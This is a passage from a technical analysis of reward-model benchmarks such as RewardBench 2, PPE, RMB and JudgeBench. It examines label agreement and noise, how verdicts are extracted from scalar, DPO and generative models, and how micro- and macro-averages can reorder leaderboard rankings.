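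This check answers only part of the criticism, because it measures how often people disagree with GPT-4 but not whether the disputed labels favor a particular kind of reward model. The agreement rate would be the same even if every disputed label favored a response in GPT-4's style.

The published scores show no sign that training on GPT-4's labels gives a reward model a large advantage on RMB. Starling-RM-34B comes from the developers of Nectar, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, so a large advantage should show in its RMB scores. But four other scalar models beat it on RMB's helpfulness pairs, even though it beats all four on PPE's human votes. This is weak evidence, because some of those four may also have trained on GPT-4's labels.

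Agreement rates also depend on what people are asked to check. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces RABench, in which several language models rank responses according to a stated principle. Two people judged whether each ranking was valid, and the benchmark keeps only the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The two agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.57. These figures imply that chance would produce about 74% agreement, as it would if each person accepted roughly 85% of the rankings. Approving a proposed ranking is also easier than choosing the better response oneself, so RABench's 89% and RMB's 75.4% aren't comparable.

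| Test set | Source of the label | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PPE human preference | One user's vote | Can't be calculated from one vote per pair |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three to five trained annotators | Weighted kappa of 0.878 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five trained annotators | Weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering |
| RMB helpfulness | GPT-4 | Human judgments match 75.4% of labels |
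| RABench | Consensus of language models | 89% between two people checking the rankings; kappa of 0.57 |

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Zhou and colleagues say that people who label preferences rarely agree with each other more than 70 to 80% of the time. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach can be higher than this agreement rate.

Suppose that a share *p* of users would prefer the first response in a pair. The best possible reward model picks the majority's favorite, so it matches a random user's vote with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. Two random users agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If two users agree on a share *a* of all pairs, the best possible accuracy against single votes lies in this range:

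$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With 75% agreement, the limit on accuracy is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if users are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, and 85% if the majority is equally large on every pair. Labels that combine several annotators' judgments have a higher limit, because one person's mistake affects them less.

PPE has only one vote per pair, which is not enough to calculate its accuracy limit. The best results may be close to that limit, since very different methods have reached similar accuracy. The ensemble of AI judges got 68.6%, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.3% for a scalar model with 72 billion parameters, trained on two large sets of preference pairs. But the two methods could also share a weakness that a better model would avoid.

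When an AI judge labels the pairs, human agreement doesn't limit accuracy, because a reward model that copied GPT-4 could match nearly all of GPT-4's labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches 83.8% of RMB's helpfulness labels and the scalar model Eurus-RM-7B matches 81.8%, while human annotators match 75.4%. The higher figures don't make either model a better judge of what people want. If Claude's and the annotators' rates held on the same pairs, the two could agree with each other on anywhere from 59% to 92% of them.

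### What more training does to each kind of split

Wang, Lin and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how the three kinds of split respond to more training data and bigger models. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, after comparing it with Reddit and Quora. The chosen answer in each pair is the one with the higher score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it.

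They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and used each pair only once. Throughout training, they measured the average Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, including HelpSteer2, which they didn't train on until later experiments. They departed from the official protocols in several ways, including the choice of items, so their results aren't directly comparable with leaderboard scores.

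| Split | Test sets | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | RM-Bench chat, OffsetBias, LLMBar | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective | MBPP-Plus, IFEval, MMLU-Pro and GPQA from PPE; MATH and HumanEvalPack from RM-Bench | No generalization to any set | Falls slightly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, rises on HumanEvalPack and GPQA | Falls on all six |
| Subjective | PPE human preference, HelpSteer2, RMB helpfulness | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

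The adversarial losses fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduced them by about the same percentage. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that reward models score attractive but flawed responses too highly partly because they were trained on too little data.

On the objective sets, they call the improvement emergent, meaning that it appears only in larger models. The evidence comes from only three model sizes, so it can't show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the change happens, or whether it is sudden.

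The subjective losses soon leveled off, and some rose. The smallest model's results differed clearly from the others', but the 72B model did no better than the 7B model.

The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues think the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. A drop in one training run is weak evidence for this, and scores on the subjective test sets showed no matching improvement.

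### Conflicting preferences or noisy labels?

Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the subjective losses stopped falling because the models had learned preferences that conflict with the annotators'. If StackExchange voters prefer short answers and the annotators prefer long ones, further training on StackExchange makes the model worse at predicting the annotators' choices, even if it gets better at judging usefulness.

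Label noise could produce the same pattern, as Wang, Lin and colleagues mention, and they show three questionable pairs from PPE. In one, the user asked for a proof or disproof of a claim about integers: if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The rejected response gives this counterexample, while the chosen one gives an invalid proof. The StackExchange-trained model scored the correct response higher (0.76 against −1.84), which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

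Noise can even make the loss rise while a model's judgment stays the same. Suppose that a reward model ranks every pair correctly, always with the same margin between the two scores, but that 25% of the labels are wrong:

| Score margin | Loss if all labels are right | Loss if 25% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Accuracy with the faulty labels is 75% in every row. As the margin grows, loss rises more on the wrong labels than it falls on the right ones, and at a margin of 3 the model's loss is worse than the 0.69 it would get for giving every response the same score. If more training increases the margins, loss will fall on clean test sets and rise on noisy ones, even when no preferences conflict. This is a good reason to publish accuracy alongside loss for subjective splits.

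Still, noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the loss didn't keep falling on HelpSteer2 either, and that dataset has careful quality control. HelpSteer2 also has separate ratings for verbosity and complexity. The loss on both rose as the models lost their preference for long answers, which is what we would expect from a conflict over length.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes also supports the conflict explanation. A 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs got 62.8%, and one trained on 2 million got 63.1%. A model of the same size trained on about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a collection of preference data for training reward models, got 65.5%. All three faced the same noise in the test labels, so that noise can't explain why the StackExchange models stayed near 63%. But RLHFlow's labels might be better in general, not just closer to Chatbot Arena users' preferences.

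In another experiment, the StackExchange models picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt in two tests of language models, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, whose AI judges have different instructions. Arena Hard's judge is told to value concise answers, and the results kept improving up to 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval's judge is told only to pick the best answer from a human perspective, and the 72B model did best after 0.6 million pairs. With more training, the models picked shorter responses, which suited only Arena Hard's judge.

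The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to show several new annotators the pairs that the 72B model gets wrong, without the original labels. If most annotators prefer the response that the model scored higher, the label is wrong. If most agree with the label, the model's scores reflect different preferences from theirs. If they split evenly, the pair has no meaningful label.

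*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a check like this on RewardBench. Three annotators, all senior PhD students in language processing, labeled 50 of the tasks that the ten best models most often got wrong. The paper reports 98% agreement, which suggests that the models were wrong. But RewardBench's pairs mostly have clearer answers than a typical chat prompt, so the same check on PPE's votes could give a very different result.

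Zhou and colleagues tried a cheaper method on RMB, in which two language models with about 70 billion parameters voted ten times each on every pair. They then gave more weight to pairs on which the votes agreed. The weighted scores predicted a reward model's performance in best-of-N selection no better than the unweighted scores did. Agreement among the votes reflects the language models' confidence, which may have little to do with whether people would agree.

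### Whether preference labels belong in a benchmark

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 around accuracy because preferences are subjective. This makes mistakes easier to interpret. A reward model that prefers the false proof about integers is wrong for any user, whereas one that prefers the shorter of two good stories may just not match the taste of the person who voted.

Frick and colleagues keep human votes because RLHF is meant to satisfy users' preferences. They also have some evidence that the votes are informative. They trained language models with nine different reward models and found that accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the trained models' Arena scores better than accuracy on the correctness part did. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when they gave more weight to the categories in which a reward model was weakest.

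This shows that votes on Chatbot Arena predict other votes there. The two sets of voters probably have similar tastes, and most of the training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 comparisons as the test. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the human-preference part became slightly less predictive, while the correctness part was unaffected. A developer whose users differ from Arena's has less reason to rely on the votes.

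But a benchmark with only checkable answers would test reward models mainly where developers need them least. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that programs can now supply accurate rewards for math and code, so reward models are hardest to replace on subjective tasks. It makes more sense to keep subjective splits but report them separately, together with who labeled the pairs and how often the labelers agreed.

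### Labels that depend on the user

When each pair has a single label, differences in taste count as errors. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the label depend on the person asking. Its 2,830 questions cover art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each comes with the user's earlier questions and a list of points the user wants addressed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses, with instructions to cover these points in the chosen one and avoid them in the rejected one.

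Human annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5. The chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for covering the user's points, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' claim that the responses in each pair differ only in this respect. On questions about society, for example, the chosen responses averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, so a reward model could get some pairs right by judging general quality.

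Ma and colleagues report a top accuracy of 75.94%, but this is Gemini 3 Flash's result on lifestyle questions alone. Weighting its three results by number of questions gives about 74.8%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the responses, which makes its score harder to compare with the others.

In the standard test, Ma and colleagues don't give reward models the user's history, because most of these models were trained only on prompts and responses, and adding the raw history makes them less accurate. If the labels depended only on the user, a model without the history could do no better than guess. Reward models do score better than that, which Ma and colleagues attribute to an overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. The standard test therefore mostly measures how well a reward model predicts a typical user's wishes from the question. Testing personalization requires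 giving the model some form of the history.

Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N selection and PPO better than earlier benchmarks for personalized reward models. They judge the resulting responses by the same kind of user-specific points they used to build the test pairs, so a close match is unsurprising. Asking the original users which response they prefer would be a more independent test.

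## Getting a verdict from each kind of reward model

A researcher has to turn a reward model's output into a choice between responses before comparing it with a label. The method depends on whether the model is a scalar classifier, a DPO model or a generative judge.

### Scores from scalar models

In *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a scalar model scores the prompt with each response separately. The order of the responses therefore can't affect the result, but three other details can.

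The first is the chat template, the set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the response begins. Wang and colleagues explain in WorldPM that the final layer typically computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). If every response in training ended with a marker and the test script leaves it out, the score comes from a different kind of token than in training. The script still runs and returns plausible numbers, so this mistake is easy to miss. A good check is to reproduce a published score before testing anything new. This is quick, since Malik and colleagues need about eight minutes to run RewardBench 2 on an average model with 8 billion parameters.

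The second is truncation. WorldPM's training used a limit of 2,048 tokens, and a test script needs some limit too. If the script cuts off the end of a long math solution, the reward model never receives the final answer, which may be the only wrong part. If the prompt alone fills the limit, the script cuts off both responses entirely and the model gets the same input twice.

In that case the two scores are equal, and RewardBench counts the pair as a failure because neither is higher. Rounding can also produce equal scores. Many developers run models in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory but can only represent multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the correct answer scored 4.48 and the short wrong one 4.47. In bfloat16 both become 4.46875, so the pair counts as a failure instead of a success.

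Counting ties as successes would be worse, because a model that gave every response the same score would get 100%. With half a point for each tie, that model would get 50%, the same as guessing.

A reversed comparison is easier to spot. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on pairs with swapped labels, and the worst of these scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25%. If an ordinary reward model scores that low, the script has probably swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

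### Probabilities from DPO models

A DPO model has no layer that outputs a score. Lambert and colleagues give the formula for its implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the DPO model and π_ref the reference model. *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels out in the comparison. β is a constant from training, and because it is positive, it doesn't change which reward is larger. The chosen response therefore wins if its log-probability rose more, or fell less, from the reference model to the DPO model than the rejected response's did.

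The verdict therefore depends on the reference model as much as on the DPO model. Suppose that the log-probabilities are as follows:

| | DPO model | Correct reference | Difference | Another reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −50 | +10 | −45 | +5 |
| Rejected response | −30 | −35 | +5 | −38 | +8 |

The chosen response wins 10 to 5 with the correct reference model but loses 5 to 8 with the other one. It also loses without a reference model, because −40 is lower than −30. RewardBench includes DPO models only when their reference model is available.

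The formula uses the probability of the whole response, so the script has to add up the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens can change the verdict. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 20, dividing by length changes the differences from 10 and 5 to 0.10 and 0.25, and the rejected response wins.

A low score for a DPO model can have causes other than a wrong reference model. On RewardBench, tulu-2-dpo-70b got 97.5% in Chat but 52.8% on Prior Sets, where the classifier Starling-RM-34B got 71.4%. A wrong reference model would probably have lowered the Chat score too. Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO models don't generalize well to the older preference data.

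Published tables don't always separate DPO models from generative judges. *Reason Only When Needed* lists seven models as generative reward models in its RM-Bench results, and six of them have "dpo" in their names. A DPO model is a language model, so it could also write out a verdict. That verdict may differ from the one its implicit reward gives, so tables should include the method used to produce each score.

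### Verdicts in text

A generative judge usually reads both responses in one prompt, and some judges favor whichever comes first. Suppose a judge picks the right response in 60% of pairs regardless of order. On the other 40%, it either always picks the first response or guesses afresh each time. Its score then depends on how the study orders the responses:

| Behavior on the other 40% | One random order | Chosen response always first | Both orders, contradictions count as wrong |
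|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Guesses afresh | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The middle column shows a practical risk, because datasets often store the chosen response before the rejected one. A script that doesn't shuffle them could give a perfect score to a judge that always favors the first response.

The last column uses JudgeBench's rule, under which a judge must pick the correct response in both orders. This removes the advantage of always picking the first response, but it makes generative judges hard to compare with scalar models, whose scores don't depend on the order. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 64.3% on JudgeBench's original 350 pairs. If each model either identified the correct response or guessed, with Claude guessing separately in each order, the scalar model would have identified it in about 29% of pairs and Claude in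 about 52%. If Claude always picked the first response instead of guessing, its figure would be 64%. Real models don't fit this simple split, but the same score is still better evidence for Claude than for the scalar model.

#### Sampling several verdicts

A generative judge can also give different verdicts when given the same prompt twice, so many studies collect several verdicts and take the majority. If a judge is right 60% of the time on every pair and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. But if it always gets the same 60% of pairs right and the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. A published score should therefore come with the number of verdicts collected per pair.

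Repeated sampling doesn't replace swapping the order of the responses, because a judge that always picks the first response will do so in every sample, and that agreement will look like confidence.

*Reason Only When Needed* first has the judge model answer several times with varied sampling settings. If at least 80% of the answers agree, that answer is final. Otherwise, the model writes out several chains of reasoning. With five answers, at least four would have to agree. A judge choosing at random between two responses would reach that level 37.5% of the time, so agreement alone is weak evidence that a pair is easy.

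The study also criticises majority voting as too coarse, because it gives careful and careless arguments equal weight. It instead trains a small model to score the chains of reasoning and keeps the verdict from the highest-scoring one. The result measures two models together, so it isn't directly comparable with the score of a judge working alone.

Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. Malik and colleagues note that the safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some of RewardBench 2's Safety prompts. Counting a blocked prompt as wrong lowers the score without measuring the model's judgment, so studies should report how many verdicts were missing.

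### One rejected response or several

In most items of RewardBench 2, the chosen response has to outscore three rejected ones instead of one. If a model won 90% of its pairwise comparisons and the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of the items. The same calculation gives 12.5% for a model that scores at random, which is wrong. Each of the four responses is equally likely to get the highest random score, so the correct figure is 25%.

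The three comparisons aren't independent because they all use the chosen response's score. If the chosen response beats one rejected response, its score is probably high, so it is more likely to beat the next. With random scores, its chance of beating the first is 1/2. After one win, its chance of beating the second is 2/3, and after two wins, its chance of beating the third is 3/4. Its chance of beating all three is the product, 1/4.

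Pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine how a reward model will do with four responses. If a model's mistakes always fall on different items, a 10% error rate in each comparison makes 30% of the items fail. If they always fall on the same items, only 10% fail. A more realistic assumption is that scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the same average for all three rejected responses:

| Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy if comparisons are independent | With bell-shaped scores | Possible range |
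|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% | 40–80% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 70–90% |
| 95% | 86% | 88% | 85–95% |

The range also limits how much of the roughly 20-point drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 the format can explain. For a model with 95% pairwise accuracy, going from two responses to four can account for at most 10 of those points. The rest must come from harder items or different averaging.

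Malik and colleagues chose four responses partly because the lower guessing rate leaves more room between a weak model and a strong one. Low scores are also easier to interpret, since 40% is worse than guessing on pairs but clearly better than guessing with four responses.

#### RMB's lists and WorldPM's pairs

RMB includes both pairs and lists, and GPT-4o's helpfulness score was 81.5% on pairs and 63.9% on lists. A model that got each comparison right 81.5% of the time, independently, would get two in a row right 66% of the time. Longer lists lower the score and dependence between comparisons raises it, so the two effects seem to roughly cancel out, although the pairs and lists may also differ in difficulty.

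Wang and colleagues use only RMB's pairs because they measure Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two responses, and they consider extending it to lists computationally challenging. They also note that RMB's original paper found a strong correlation between results on pairs and results on lists.

The first reason is mainly one of convenience. The Bradley-Terry formula has a standard extension to lists, in which the probability that the chosen response wins is

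$$P(c \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_i e^{r(y_i)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the list. This needs only one score per response. But the losses would be on a different scale, because four equal scores give a loss of 1.39, while two give 0.69. Using pairs throughout keeps WorldPM's test sets more comparable with one another.

The correlation supports using pairs to rank reward models, but not to estimate their scores on lists. GPT-4o's scores on pairs and lists differ by almost 18 points. WorldPM's RMB results therefore shouldn't appear next to list results, or next to an average of the two formats.

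### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2's Ties domain needs a different rule. Malik and colleagues give the example "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, but it shouldn't strongly prefer red to green. If it did, a language model trained on its scores with reinforcement learning could learn to answer "red" every time.

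The Ties score combines two tests. The first is accuracy, which requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. The second requires the margin between right and wrong answers to be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest right answers. Here are scores from three imaginary reward models, with the margin measured from the lowest right answer to the highest wrong one:

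| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Violet | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Brown (wrong) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin between right and wrong | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Spread of right answers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy test | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Margin test | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Malik and colleagues describe the result as a weighted score but don't give the weights in the paper. They also don't specify exactly how to measure the margin. If it were the difference between the average scores of the right and wrong answers, Model B would pass with a margin of 1.8. Anyone who wants to reproduce a Ties score should use the published code rather than reimplement it from the description.

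#### Does training give a reason to expect this margin?

One objection to the margin test is that ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives no reason to expect a reward model to pass it. Every training pair has a winner, and the loss has no separate term for two equally good answers. If "red" and "violet" never appear in the same pair, the loss does not directly limit the difference between their scores.

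The objection is weaker when the training data includes such pairs. The loss is lowest when the score difference equals the log-odds of the labels. If annotators prefer "red" to "violet" 60% of the time, the ideal difference is 0.41. If they prefer a right answer to a wrong one 95% of the time, it is 2.94. A model that learned both perfectly would pass the test. But a preference dataset may have few questions like the one about the rainbow.

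Results from Malik and colleagues suggest that a Bradley-Terry model's Ties score depends heavily on its training data and starting model. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the Tulu and Skywork preference datasets, separately and together, and reported the best model for each combination of data and starting model. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties with Tulu, 56.0 with Skywork and 87.6 with both. With both datasets, the best model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored only 60.6. Bradley-Terry training can therefore produce high Ties scores, but not reliably. The scores also include the accuracy test, so they don't show how often each model passed the margin test.

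There is little evidence yet that the Ties score matters in practice. It correlated less with best-of-N results than most other domains' scores did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the tasks they used, none of which directly requires treating equally good answers alike.

### Picking the best response or rating each one

For generative judges, Malik and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt. With a ranking prompt, the judge gets all four responses and picks the best. With a rating prompt, it gets one response at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. The benchmark then treats the ratings like a scalar model's scores.

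Rating avoids order effects because the judge rates each response in a separate prompt. A ranking prompt can list four responses in 24 orders. Testing all of them would take a lot of compute, but four prompts are enough to put each response in each position once.

The weakness of ratings is that judges often give several responses the same score. Malik and colleagues award partial credit for these ties. If the correct response ties for the highest rating with one other, the judge gets 0.5 points, with two others 0.33, and with three others 0.25. A judge that rated every response 8 would get 25%, the same as guessing, but zero under the strict rule that RewardBench applies to scalar models.

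For each judge, the benchmark reports the better result from the two prompts, because, as Malik and colleagues explain, there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge. This is reasonable for estimating what a judge can do, but someone who uses the same judge with only one of the prompts may get a lower score. A ranking prompt doesn't work for the Ties domain, because a single pick gives no margins.

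#### Gemini 2.5 Pro's Math score

Gemini 2.5 Pro's Math score was 53.4% in the June 2025 version of the RewardBench 2 paper and 89.8% in the later version. The choice between two prompts probably doesn't explain the change, because the earlier version also used both prompts and reported the better result, and its appendix describes them in the same words as the later version.

Both scores probably came from rating prompts, the only prompts that give partial credit. If both scores cover all 183 Math items, a judge without partial credit could score 53.0% (97 items) or 53.6% (98 items), but not 53.4%. It could also score 89.6% (164 items) or 90.2% (165 items), but not 89.8%.

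Another possible cause is the model itself. The earlier table lists a preview release, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, while the later one lists gemini-2.5-pro, so the scores may belong to different releases. A limit on the length of the judge's output could also have cut off some answers before the rating. The earlier scores partly fit this explanation:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Difference |
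|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 65.3 | 65.7 | −0.4 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 46.9 | 55.3 | −8.4 |
| Math | 53.4 | 81.1 | −27.7 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 90.9 | −2.8 |
| Focus | 83.1 | 86.7 | −3.6 |
| Ties | 69.7 | 83.4 | −13.7 |

Pro was furthest behind in Math, where a judge is likely to write the most before giving a rating. But it was also well behind in Ties, where the questions are short and simple. The paper doesn't explain why. Until someone reruns the preview release with the current code, the 36-point increase isn't evidence that Gemini became better at judging math.

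### Reporting loss instead of accuracy

Some studies report the average loss instead of a verdict, as WorldPM does in its scaling experiments. Loss depends on the size of each score difference, so it can show gradual improvement before any verdict changes. But as the Schrödinger's cat example showed, loss also depends on the scale of the scores, which can make a worse model look better.

Suppose that one reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and another 80%, each with the same margin on every pair. The first three rows show the 90% model at different scales:

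| Accuracy | Margin | Loss | Loss at the best possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one above it, but its loss is slightly lower. A study that reported only the loss would rank the two in the wrong order.

One remedy, shown in the last column, is to multiply all of a model's scores by the constant that gives the lowest loss on the test set. Wang and colleagues do something similar when they compare results with and without style control. They fit a weight on the score difference in both cases, and they mention in a footnote that this makes the losses lower than in their original calculation. One paper can therefore report two losses for the same model on the same test set, and only the original losses are directly comparable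 with the scaling results.

For DPO models, loss also depends on β. In the example above, where the two log-ratios differ by 5, the loss is 0.47 if β is 0.1 and 0.007 if β is 1, although the verdict is the same. Generative judges that only name a winner don't produce a loss, so their results can't be compared with those of a study that reports loss.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the variance of a reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues, cited by Malik and colleagues, found that both variance and accuracy affect the results of RLHF. How much the overall scale of the scores matters depends on the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying every score by ten would therefore not change the relative rewards, although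 it could change the reported loss a great deal.

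## Selecting items and averaging results

After collecting the verdicts, a researcher has to decide which items to count and how to combine their verdicts into one score. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two models, even if every verdict stays the same.

Suppose a benchmark sorts its items into *K* groups, such as math and safety. Group *k* has *n_k* items, and the model gets *c_k* of them right. The two usual averages are

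$$\text{micro-average} = \frac{\sum_k c_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad\qquad \text{macro-average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

A micro-average gives every item the same weight. A macro-average gives every group the same weight, so an item in a small group counts for more.

### The official averages

| Benchmark | Official overall score |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | Weighted mean within each section, then the mean of the section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight |
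| RM-Bench | Mean of the scores for chat, math, code and safety |
| JudgeBench | Share of correct verdicts on all 350 pairs |
| PPE | Two separate scores: the share of human votes matched, and the mean of the five correctness tests |
| RMB | Mean of four scores, for pairs and lists in both helpfulness and harmlessness |
| RewardBench 2 | Mean of the six domain scores |

JudgeBench is the only one of the six whose single overall score is a micro-average. Tan and colleagues don't use that name, but their overall scores match the share of all pairs judged correctly. For example, they report 80.86% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting, which is 283 of 350 pairs.

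GPT-4o's scores fit the RMB rule. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 63.9% on the helpfulness lists and 68.2% on the harmlessness lists. It gets 81.5% on the helpfulness pairs. For the four scores to average 73.8%, it would need about 81.6% on the harmlessness pairs, which is plausible.

Equal weights for domains mean very unequal weights for prompts. In RM-Bench, each domain contributes 25 of the 100 possible points:

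| RM-Bench domain | Prompts | Points per prompt with equal domain weights | Points per prompt in a micro-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Code | 228 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 441 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Math | 529 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A chat prompt therefore counts about four times as much as a math prompt. A reward model that improves from all wrong to all right on ten chat prompts gains 1.9 points overall, compared with 0.5 for ten math prompts. The RM-Bench paper also gives a count of 447 math prompts, which would make the ratio 3.5.

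A micro-average wouldn't clearly be better. Math and safety would make up 73% of the score, and safety is by far the easiest domain. Equal domain weights at least prevent safety from dominating the score just because it has many prompts.

RewardBench 2 has the same imbalance. Each of its 102 Ties questions counts almost five times as much as each of its 495 Focus items.

### How a macro-average changed the order on JudgeBench

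Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, an experimental scalar reward model, scores 83.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 86.2% for o3-mini (high). Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that these scores are macro-averages, while JudgeBench's official implementation uses a micro-average.

The category scores are enough to correct this. An appendix to the JudgeBench paper mentions 46 math pairs instead of 56, but that would make a total of 340, and GPT-4o's math score of exactly 75% is impossible with 46 pairs. Converting the percentages back into correct verdicts gives:

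| Model | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Math (56) | Coding (42) | Total (350) | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 123 | 77 | 50 | 36 | 286 | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 104 | 88 | 49 | 42 | 283 | 80.9% | 86.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 118 | 74 | 50 | 33 | 275 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 96 | 85 | 48 | 39 | 268 | 76.6% | 81.9% |

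For the 40M model, the two calculations are

$$\frac{123+77+50+36}{350} = 81.7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{79.9+78.6+89.3+85.7}{4} = 83.4\%$$

The official average puts the 40M model ahead of o3-mini (high), and the standard 8B model ahead of o3-mini (medium). The macro-average reverses both rankings. The 40M model judges 19 more knowledge pairs correctly than o3-mini (high) does, but six fewer coding pairs. In the macro-average, the 19 knowledge pairs count for 3.1 points and the six coding pairs count for 3.6.

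The mistake disadvantaged the paper's own models. Zhilin Wang tested the 40M model himself and got a micro-average of about 82%, compared with 80.9% for o3-mini (high) on the leaderboard. His result probably differs from the published one by one pair. In a test for overfitting, he measured 80.5% on the knowledge pairs, which is 124 correct instead of 123. That extra correct verdict would bring the total to 287, or exactly 82%.

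The 40M model's published lead is only three pairs, which is too small to show that it is the better judge. Zhilin Wang's knowledge scores for two other Skywork-Reward-V2 models also differ from the published ones, by one pair and by three, so differences between test runs can be as large as the lead.

#### Is the micro-average the better choice?

A macro-average can be reasonable, because the size of a JudgeBench category is a poor guide to its importance. The knowledge category has 154 pairs because Tan and colleagues randomly kept 11 from each of 14 disciplines, while coding has 42 because their procedure produced that many.

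Using a larger knowledge set of 770 pairs didn't change the order of the six models tested, although individual scores moved by up to 4.3 points. Including all 770 pairs in the benchmark would have raised knowledge's share of the micro-average to 80%, while its share of the macro-average would have stayed at 25%.

The macro-average is less precise than the micro-average because it relies heavily on the small categories. For a model with 50% accuracy in every category, the standard error is about 3.0 points for the macro-average and 2.7 for the micro-average. The difference is small, so someone who cares equally about all four skills could reasonably prefer the macro-average, but they would have to recalculate every score in the comparison.

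Liu, Zeng and colleagues may have mixed macro-averages and micro-averages in the JudgeBench column of their main comparison. They list GPT-4o at 59.8%, which is its macro-average, while its official score is 56.6%. But they list InternLM2-7B-Reward at 59.4%, which matches its official micro-average, while its macro-average would be 59.8%. If they tested InternLM2-7B-Reward again, the match with its official score could be a coincidence.

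Their table of JudgeBench categories also mislabels a model. It lists "o3-mini", without a reasoning setting, but the four scores are those that Tan and colleagues report for o1-mini, an older model. The average of 70.3% is therefore listed under the wrong model, and it is also the wrong kind of average. Under the official rule, o1-mini scores 65.7%.

### The two parts of JudgeBench

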